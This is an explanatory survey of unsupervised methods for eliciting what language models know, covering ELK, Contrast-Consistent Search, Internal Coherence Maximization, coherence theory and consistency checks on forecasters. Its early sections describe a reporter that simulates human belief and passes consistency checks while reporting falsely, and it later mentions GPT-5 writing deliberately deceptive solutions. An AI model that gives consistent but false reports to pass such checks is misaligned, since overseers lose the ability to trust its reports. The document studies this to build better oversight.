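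The same thing could happen with ordinary training labels. Suppose a model labels proofs as valid or invalid, and some contain a flaw that nearly every reader would miss. For each of these flawed proofs, a labeller whose labels match readers' verdicts marks "this proof is valid" true and "this proof is invalid" false. A model trained on these labels learns to write proofs that look valid. More human labels would not help unless they came from people who could find the flaw. A useful anchor has to be independent of what readers would believe, such as the result of a formal proof checker.

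Christiano and colleagues considered checking for consistency by comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. Two situations might be almost identical, except that people could see the tampering in only one. If the reporter mentioned tampering only in that one, that would suggest it was simulating a person. They hoped that keeping false answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons would take more computation than reporting the truth, so that training would favour the direct translator.

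They concluded that a bad reporter could learn to pass the checks without reporting honestly. They suspected that this is always possible, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They also thought that passing the checks this way would sometimes take less computation than translating a very complicated model of the world into human terms. However, they called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would give honest reporting a large advantage.

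The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a simple example of how a reporter's answers could be consistent but false. The reporter could choose one possible situation that matches the camera's pictures and answer every question about that situation. Its answers would then agree with each other and with the pictures, whether or not the situation was real.

### How many features behave like truth

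Burns and colleagues' method could still work if truth were one of only a few features that are both consistent and salient. We could then list the candidates and use a few correct labels to choose between them, as with the linear functions earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could obey the negation rule. They expect further consistency rules to have the same problem, though they call this speculation.

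Choosing from the list could also be hard, because it requires true labels for questions on which the candidate features disagree and someone knows the truth. Misconceptions that experts have debunked would separate popular belief from expert belief, but a feature that tracks expert belief would pass the same test as one that tracks truth. Questions that nobody can answer might help, because a feature that tracks human belief should give a probability near 50 per cent to their answers. That wouldn't work where people are confident and wrong.

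Only experiments can settle how salient truth is, and Burns and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy on other tasks, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same task. They also tried a simpler method, which subtracts the activations of each "no" text from those of the matching "yes" text and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. This method uses neither loss term and was right 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for the full method.

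That last result shows that something related to truth was salient in these models, but it also suggests that the consistency term contributed little. Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing one term at a time. On five datasets where the full method worked well with Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 81 to 100 per cent without the consistency term, but only 60 to 70 per cent without the confidence term. They explain that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary widely. In a direction where they hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 even if the direction is unrelated to truth.

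Negation still played a part, because the researchers built it into the data by pairing each text with its opposite. The research group EleutherAI notes that looking for the largest differences between such pairs by itself favours features that obey the negation rule. The method's success therefore seems to come mostly from well-matched pairs in which truth is the most prominent difference.

Truth isn't always the most salient difference, even when nobody has added a distraction. The COPA dataset asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. Schouten and Bloem found that the direction that best fitted the negation rule on this dataset tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. For example, the two options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. This direction picked the right option only 53 per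 cent of the time. The direction with the second-best fit was right 70 per cent of the time, but labels were needed to show that it was more accurate.

### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and subtracted averages within each group instead of across the whole dataset. With the random words, this tends to put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Within the "Banana" group, the combined feature described earlier is on in every "positive" text, so subtracting the group's average removes it.

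These were the results on Mistral-7B, where the default questions asked whether factual claims were true, without any distraction:

| Test | Original method | With grouping | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion stated | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Factual claims, default wording | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Factual claims, with instructions from "Professor Smith" | 76% | 76% | 81% |

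Grouping recovered much of the lost accuracy in the first two tests but didn't affect the gap between the last two. The text in the final test began by describing a professor who had been told to research each claim carefully and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar gap with Chinchilla and argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the probe is detecting the model's knowledge. But the instructions may affect whether the model evaluates a claim at all. Burns and colleagues had listed this evaluation among their method's requirements, since without it there is no judgment for the probe to find.

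Other repairs changed the search. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) tried a different loss, which improved accuracy even though the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues note that this clustering casts doubt on whether the outputs are probabilities. Schouten and Bloem replaced the gradual training with an equation that can be solved directly, so the result no longer depends on the starting weights. Accuracy was about the same as the original method's, but the solution also shows how many directions fit the negation rule well. If one direction fits clearly best, that suggests the pairs differ in only one important way, which need not be truth. EleutherAI also required paraphrases of a statement to get the same answer, but a labeller that reports human beliefs would meet that requirement too.

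None of these repairs solves the problem of the human simulator. Laurito and colleagues say explicitly that grouping can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. Their use of averaging helps explain why. Averaging the two texts in a pair is meant to cancel any feature that takes opposite values in them, so that the grouping leaves truth intact, but this also protects what people would believe, since that takes opposite values too. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, suggests studying the network's internal mechanisms to see whether it represents truth in a structurally different way from other features, which would be evidence that no consistency check provides.

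## Searching for the most coherent set of labels

The negation rule leaves a labeller free to answer each question either way, because it doesn't link one question to another. To link questions, Wen and colleagues developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that searches for labels that obey simple logical rules and that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. In several tests, models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones. Other researchers have since come close to the same results with much simpler methods, and have found conditions in which such methods fail.

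### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

> *U* = α*P* − *I*

Here *I* is the number of violations and *P* measures how well the labels predict one another. The model reads all the items except one, with their labels, and assigns a probability to the remaining item's label. It does this for every item in turn, and *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *P* is zero if the model is certain of every label, and otherwise negative. The weight α is usually 50.

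Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of the first two should be true, and exactly one of the last two. Four of the 16 possible labellings satisfy this rule, which can't choose among them. Mutual prediction can. If statement 2 is true, a model that knows what "harmless" means will expect statement 4 to be true as well. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative:

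| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the others | *P* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | 0.90 | −0.42 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 0.80 | −0.89 | −45 |
| False, true, true, false | 0 | 0.30 | −4.82 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 2 | 0.95 | −0.21 | −14 |

The third labelling scores badly because no single idea explains its labels. The second reverses every label in the first and is almost as coherent, since its labels would be right if "harmless" meant "harmful". It scores lower than the first only because the model has learned what "harmless" means.

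The last labelling breaks the rule twice and still gets the best score, because a model can easily predict a label that never changes. The penalty for violations is too small to prevent this. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so removing a pair adds 2 points, and raising the probability of one label from 50 to 52 per cent adds almost as much. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing *U* alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

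### The search

A large dataset has too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM builds up a good one gradually:

1. It labels a few items at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, usually an unlabelled one that shares a constraint with items already in the set.
3. It gives this item the label that the model considers most probable in light of the other labels.
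4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it repairs the pair with ConsistencyFix, which keeps the best-scoring combination that the rule allows.
5. It accepts the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by *d*, it accepts the change with probability *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* starts at 10 and gradually shrinks.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. In the experiments, ICM needed between two and four rounds per item on average.

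Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. A fall of 5 points has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at first, but only about 2 per cent after 1,000 rounds. The search needs to accept some falls because each new item adds another negative term to *P*. A new label raises the score only if it makes the existing labels predictable enough to offset that term.

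The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters because a correct label may contradict wrong labels already in the set. Early versions of NELL would have rejected the correct label, since they always kept the older belief. ICM tries changing the older labels before accepting or rejecting the result, which makes it fairly robust to poor initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

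### Results without an answer key

Wen and colleagues turned three existing datasets into true-or-false tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, it judged which of two responses to a user was more helpful and harmless. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, and tested them on new items:

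| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

ICM also beat Contrast-Consistent Search by between 10 and 28 points on these tasks. Its advantage over people on Alpaca is less surprising because the human training labels were probably noisy. Each came from only one person, whereas each test label was the majority verdict of four people.

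In a more demanding trial with Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs of responses into groups because the full set was too long for a model to read at once. They trained a copy of the model on all the groups but one, used it to relabel the group left out, and repeated this for every group. When related labels clashed, they kept the one the model was most confident about and changed the others to fit. They then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on high-quality human labels for the same pairs.

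The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus, so they show only which answers that model rated higher.

Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models on comparisons where the better answer was known. When each was trained on 5,000 pairs, the Sonnet reward model that used human labels was more accurate on average than the one that used ICM labels. The human-label model reached 66 per cent on two hard sets of comparisons, where most of the other reward models were close to chance. But training on 5,000 ICM labels gave better accuracy than training on 512 human labels. In this trial, then, coherence was a good substitute for human labels when they were scarce, but less so when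 many careful ones were available.

### What the constraints contributed

To measure the effect of the logical rules, Wen and colleagues ran ICM without them. The results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every item. Llama's accuracy before any training may explain part of the difference. It was about 60 per cent on TruthfulQA and 50 per cent on Alpaca, so the model's own predictions on Alpaca were a weaker check against giving every item the same label.

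Removing the rules often left the best runs as good but made bad runs more common. Wen and colleagues therefore attribute most of ICM's success to mutual prediction. They suggest that mutual prediction also enforces looser, probabilistic kinds of consistency that would be hard to write as rules.

Results from the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written support this view. People's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate. With labels that ICM found under the same consistency constraint, a model reached 79.7 per cent accuracy, nearly as high as with true labels. The constraint can't explain the gap between the people and ICM, because both satisfied it.

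Mutual prediction has its own limit, because ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model under the description it receives. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by generating pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". They counted that poem as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A preference for poems that mention the sun is coherent, but the model had no reason to connect it with the quality of poems.

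Everyday morality seems to be one of them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to short descriptions of people's behaviour. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense judgments about whether an action was wrong, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. The "correct" labels were the judgments of crowd workers, so high accuracy means that ICM recovered what those workers thought. A moral mistake that most of them shared would have counted as a right answer.

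Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and models did much better with ICM's. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this comparison with opinion surveys. They showed a model example questions with labels for how people in a country, or supporters of an American party, had answered. The model then had to predict that group's most common answers to other questions. Its accuracy with ICM's labels was 71.7 per cent for countries and 81.9 per cent for parties, about the same as with correct labels. It was roughly eight points lower with equally accurate labels that had random errors.

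This is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Random errors make it harder to tell what the labels have in common, whereas ICM's errors fit one idea. That helps when the idea is close to the intended one, but would hurt if it were a misconception. In the surveys, models that had seen ICM labels also contradicted themselves less often than models that had seen correct labels, but weren't clearly more accurate. Real groups of people presumably don't hold perfectly consistent opinions.

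### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM was necessary by removing the mutual-prediction score and trying other parts of the procedure, separately and in combination.

Showing the model examples helped a great deal, even when their labels were random. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a percentage point of that achieved with correctly labelled examples. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

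Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency on the model's own verdicts. Where the model had accepted several different answers to one problem, they kept only the answer it was most confident about. Fine-tuning on the repaired labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA. The constraint was more useful here than the experiments with ICM would suggest. Choosing between rival answers uses differences in confidence that are lost when each answer gets a separate yes-or-no verdict. It can't help when the model is most confident about a wrong answer.

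A third method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as labelled examples for the next. Two rounds gave most of the benefit.

The simple methods stopped improving with more data. GSM8K and Alpaca contain over ten times as many training items as Wen and colleagues used. With correct labels, training on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. With self-generated labels, accuracy mostly stayed the same, and sometimes collapsed to 50–55 per cent after one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, instead of updating them during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale because it would have needed too many predictions. Each step has to predict all the existing labels again, so labelling *n* items takes at least about *n*²/2 predictions, which is 33,000 for 256 items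 and 3.3 million for 2,560.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the author-gender task, it peaked at about 65 per cent and fell to 60. Someone with an answer key could stop the search at its peak, but ICM is meant for people who don't have one. But a member of Wen and colleagues' team replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model, and both Mahbub and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues got good results from ICM. The method can evidently work, though perhaps not reliably.

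The original results are harder to interpret because the prompts ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number next. Removing the space improved the model's accuracy before training, so ICM had less room to improve it than first appeared.

The constraint for TruthfulQA used the answer key. It treated labels as consistent only if answers with the same label were in fact all true or all false. For a question with six answers, this reduces 64 possible labellings to two, so one obviously false answer determines the labels of the other five. Some of the 90.9 per cent may therefore be due to information from the answer key. That probably wasn't the main cause, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any constraint.

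### Stress tests

The datasets in these experiments were unusually favourable because truth was a prominent feature, true and false items were roughly equal in number, and every item had a right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn.

They tested a bootstrapping method that needs less compute in place of ICM, because earlier work had found that the two produced labels of similar accuracy. The version they describe has no step for repairing contradictions. They also tested several probes of a model's activations, including Contrast-Consistent Search. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM, although its constraints wouldn't prevent the first two failures below.

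In the first test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. For most methods, this lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, so the effect seems to depend on how noticeable the distraction is. A labeller that always sides with the professor chooses exactly one solution from each pair, so its mistakes are consistent errors.

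The next test used statements by politicians, which had separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted for left-wing statements, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Nearly every method still tracked political leaning when prompted for factually correct statements, and the only exceptions were some combinations of many probes. With online comments, most methods tended to identify toxic comments even when prompted for sexually explicit ones, but bootstrapping did better.

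Canavan and colleagues then varied the balance of the training data. In one task, models had to detect sequences of computer commands that downloaded and ran malicious software. Developers looking for such attacks will usually have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every safe sequence ranks above every malicious one. One probe, trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of the command data, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, however, some probes worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, though they did much worse when every solution was right.

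Uneven data also makes a failed search harder to notice. Assigning the same label to every item is a sign of collapse on Alpaca, but it is correct if every command in a set is safe.

The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and leave the political claims in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematical solutions. This share would be 50 per cent if a method scored both kinds of claim the same way. It was below 60 per cent for every method that hadn't trained on labels for this task, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training a model on these scores would teach it to treat contested opinions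 as facts.

Combining several probes, or adding some training on an easy labelled task, sometimes helped but never solved all three problems. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned that such failures would go unnoticed. The team could detect the failures only because it had the correct labels.

### More accurate but less coherent

In one case from Mahbub and colleagues' survey experiments, the most coherent labels were clearly not the best. ICM did worst at predicting opinions in Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, the researchers found the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the others, supplied the correct answers to four of them, and ran ICM again with those answers held fixed.

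Accuracy on new questions improved for all three countries, and for Nigeria it rose by more than 30 points, to 70 per cent. The coherence scores fell at the same time. The search had originally found labels that fitted together better but described Nigerian opinion less accurately. Because its errors were consistent with one another, a higher coherence score would have been a bad reason to trust the labels.

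The choice of questions made a large difference. With four correct answers to randomly chosen questions, accuracy for Nigeria was only 42 per cent. Low predictability can therefore show where an anchor would be most useful, even if high predictability doesn't show that a label is right. This works only if the model's wrong answers have low confidence, because the method would not select questions that the model answers wrongly with high confidence.

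### Why coherence might favour truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. We can calculate it one answer at a time:

> χ = log₂ *p*(first answer) + log₂ *p*(second answer, given the first) + …

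The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers with the model's help. Coherent answers can be compressed into fewer bits, so preferring coherence means preferring simplicity. Statisticians call such a preference a regularizer and use it to stop a learner from fitting chance patterns in a small set of labels.

In one of the paper's examples, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent divide equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food, since mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each get 35 per cent. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, so it has the highest coherence, at −1.7 compared with −2.5 for mustard and ketchup.

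ICM's score is slightly different because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones. Suppose one person in a hundred puts vinegar on both foods and nobody puts it on only one. The coherence of that combination is only −6.6. But either answer predicts the other with certainty, so ICM's *P* is 0, the highest possible value and the same as for mayonnaise. A small, tightly connected set of false beliefs could get a high *P* in the same way. Because the two scores can differ this much, a theorem about coherence doesn't automatically apply to ICM.

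The main results concern a learner that has *N* correct labels and balances its accuracy on them against a penalty for incoherence. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy over all the questions is at least

> 1 − √((2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*), where *G* = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ *e*

The guarantee depends on how coherent the true answers are according to the pretrained model. We can see how much by taking 1,000 yes-or-no questions, treating them as independent, and supposing that the learner gets 1,000 correct labels for questions drawn at random, with repeats. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives these results:

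| Probability the pretrained model gives to the right answer | Bits needed to describe the truth | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every question | 14.5 | 74% |
| 90% on every question | 152 | 21% |
| 99% on 900 questions, 1% on 100 | 677 | None |

In the second row, the bound guarantees less than guessing would achieve, so it is very loose. Qiu and colleagues prove that the bound is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generated the data. But they stress that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, and they haven't compared coherence directly with other regularizers. In the third row, the model has confident misconceptions about a tenth of the questions. Each misconception adds a penalty of nearly 7 bits, and the guarantee disappears.

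The theory also defines accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data. For a pretrained language model, that process is largely people writing text. Where people are usually wrong, the theorem therefore concerns agreement with them rather than correctness.

Moreover, ICM uses no correct labels. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's pretraining already contains the equivalent of supervision. They conjecture that, with the right number of unlabelled questions, maximizing coherence alone is roughly equivalent to the learner in the theorem, but they give only a heuristic argument.

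They consider the objection that a search for coherence might settle on a conspiracy theory. They answer that most such theories conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and so have low coherence. This answer is reasonable for isolated errors, which the model's other knowledge may correct, but it doesn't address a misconception that the rest of the model's knowledge supports.

Qiu and colleagues accept that the pretrained model must already be fairly truthful. They require that the true set of answers be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Otherwise, they write, the search may end in a "coherent-but-false equilibrium". But the search can still select a false set when this condition is met. For example, a model might give a probability of 50 per cent to a popular but false set of answers, 30 per cent to the true set, and 1 per cent to each of 20 others. The true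 set has a coherence of −1.7, better than the average of −2.3, but a search for the maximum will select the false one.

Their experiments are preliminary, and the results are mixed. In one, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. This suggests that coherence can expose errors that a weak judge would miss, at least when the errors result from an instruction to deceive.

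In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions, with its other answers in view. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike, which made them more coherent but no better as explanations. Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up where this change in style was especially clear.

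Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) offer a second theoretical defence in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities to answers however a question is worded. Their method replaces an incoherent model with the nearest coherent one, and they prove that the replacement is closer to an ideal model, as long as the ideal model is itself coherent.

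Making a model coherent can bring its probabilities closer to the truth but make it right less often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10 per cent under one wording of a question and 60 per cent under another. If we measure distance by squared error, the nearest coherent model gives it 35 per cent under both. The total squared error falls from 0.97 to 0.845, as the theorem guarantees. But the original model favoured the correct answer under one wording, and the coherent model favours it under neither.

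The theorem holds for every coherent model that could serve as the ideal, including one that assigns the correct answer zero probability under both wordings. The squared distance to that model also falls by 0.125, from 0.37 to 0.245. If a model already gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, the procedure leaves it unchanged.

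## Checks across related questions

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and will bet at those prices. We can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays £1.20 and gets £1 back, losing 20p whatever the weather. If both probabilities were 0.4, we would buy the tickets from the forecaster instead and also make 20p.

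A set of bets like this is usually called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that we can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts break the laws of probability. Forecasts that obey those laws are called coherent. (The last section used the word differently, to mean that a model could predict the answers from one another.) The laws cover more than negation. For example, suppose a model gives a strike a probability of 0.5, and gives a factory closing a probability of 0.4 if there is a strike. To be coherent, it has to give a probability of 0.2 to both happening.

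### An improvement in every outcome

The squared-error score, or Brier score, is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" will come true, so forecasts of 0.6 for each score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 in total. Forecasts of 0.5 for each score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better whether or not it rains.

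This is an example of a general theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome. De Finetti studied the squared-error case. Predd, Osherson and colleagues, in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), proved the theorem for every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

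For squared error, the proof is geometric. If we plot each pair of forecasts as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two possible outcomes are the ends of that line. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from either end to the original point (0.52) is the squared distance to the new point (0.50) plus the square of the distance moved (0.02). With more questions, the line becomes a solid shape with the outcomes at its corners, and moving to the nearest point in the shape reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that the argument also works if we enforce only some of the rules.

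This is the strongest general result in favor of consistency, because it guarantees better forecasts without an answer key. But the improvement can be tiny, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far the forecasts can be from the truth. Suppose another forecaster gives 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain, and the day is dry. These forecasts are coherent, but they score 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, more than three times as bad as the incoherent pair. Predd and colleagues also prove that no other set of forecasts does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome, so logic alone gives no reason to change forecasts that are already coherent.

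As with Mohri and colleagues' method, the guarantee covers only the total error, so the repair can make a single forecast worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45 per cent for both. If the true chances are 40 and 30 per cent, the repair moves the first forecast away from the correct value but reduces the total squared distance from the truth from 0.04 to 0.025.

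Two forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when each is well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it rates at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a model always predicts rain correctly, with a probability of 1 or 0, but gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5 every day. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, yet the two probabilities never add up to 1. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, calculates the minimum miscalibration that a set of answers proves. Across seven combinations of a predictor and a dataset, this minimum ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points of average calibration error. The method can't attribute the error to a particular question, and a result of zero means only that the answers don't rule out perfect calibration.

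### Mistakes in superhuman chess

Fluri and colleagues wanted to find errors in systems whose answers no person is skilled enough to mark. In 2023 the clearest examples were chess engines. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent.

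Another check is to play the move the engine recommends, which should leave its rating of the position roughly unchanged. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68 per cent to zero once the move was played. A beginner can see that something is wrong without being able to choose a better move.

The researchers found up to nine times as many serious failures when they used an algorithm to search for troublesome positions as when they sampled positions at random. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

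The researchers also tested language models, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 per cent of pairs. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A, in 58.8 per cent of tests. GPT-3.5 did better on bail decisions, where only 5 per cent of 1,560 suspects would have been refused bail but granted it if their criminal record had been worse. Fluri and colleagues think this was because each case had only a few features, so the model could follow a simple rule, though a rule can be consistent without being legally sound.

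### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

These checks are useful for forecasting because they can be run before anyone knows the outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecaster's consistency predicts its later accuracy. They began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as negations, paraphrases and combinations of two questions. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated 2,000 possible pairings for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relation.

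The researchers measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market with logarithmic pricing. For an event with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, the profit is

> −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Two forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 that should add up to 1 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because mistakes near 0 or 1 cost more in this market.

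They compared these profits with Brier scores for forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Rule | Correlation on market questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
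| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least their sum minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was much more informative than negation, perhaps because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules perfectly but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But the combined correlations are only a little higher than those between the Brier score and the error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which were 0.55 and 0.38. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so some of the correlation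 probably reflects general ability.

A newer study found a closer match. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, about the next day's return on various stocks. They divided returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ran from about 0.2p per £1 staked against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20p against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.)

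The same study contains evidence that much of the inconsistency is systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, so averaging helped only modestly. Adding an irrelevant note to the question had a much larger effect, at worst increasing the profit about tenfold. In one of the most damaging notes, the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". If a note like that pulls the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards 70 per cent, they add up to more than 100 per cent and a check can catch the error, but the negation check would not catch a habit of pulling every probability towards 50 per cent.

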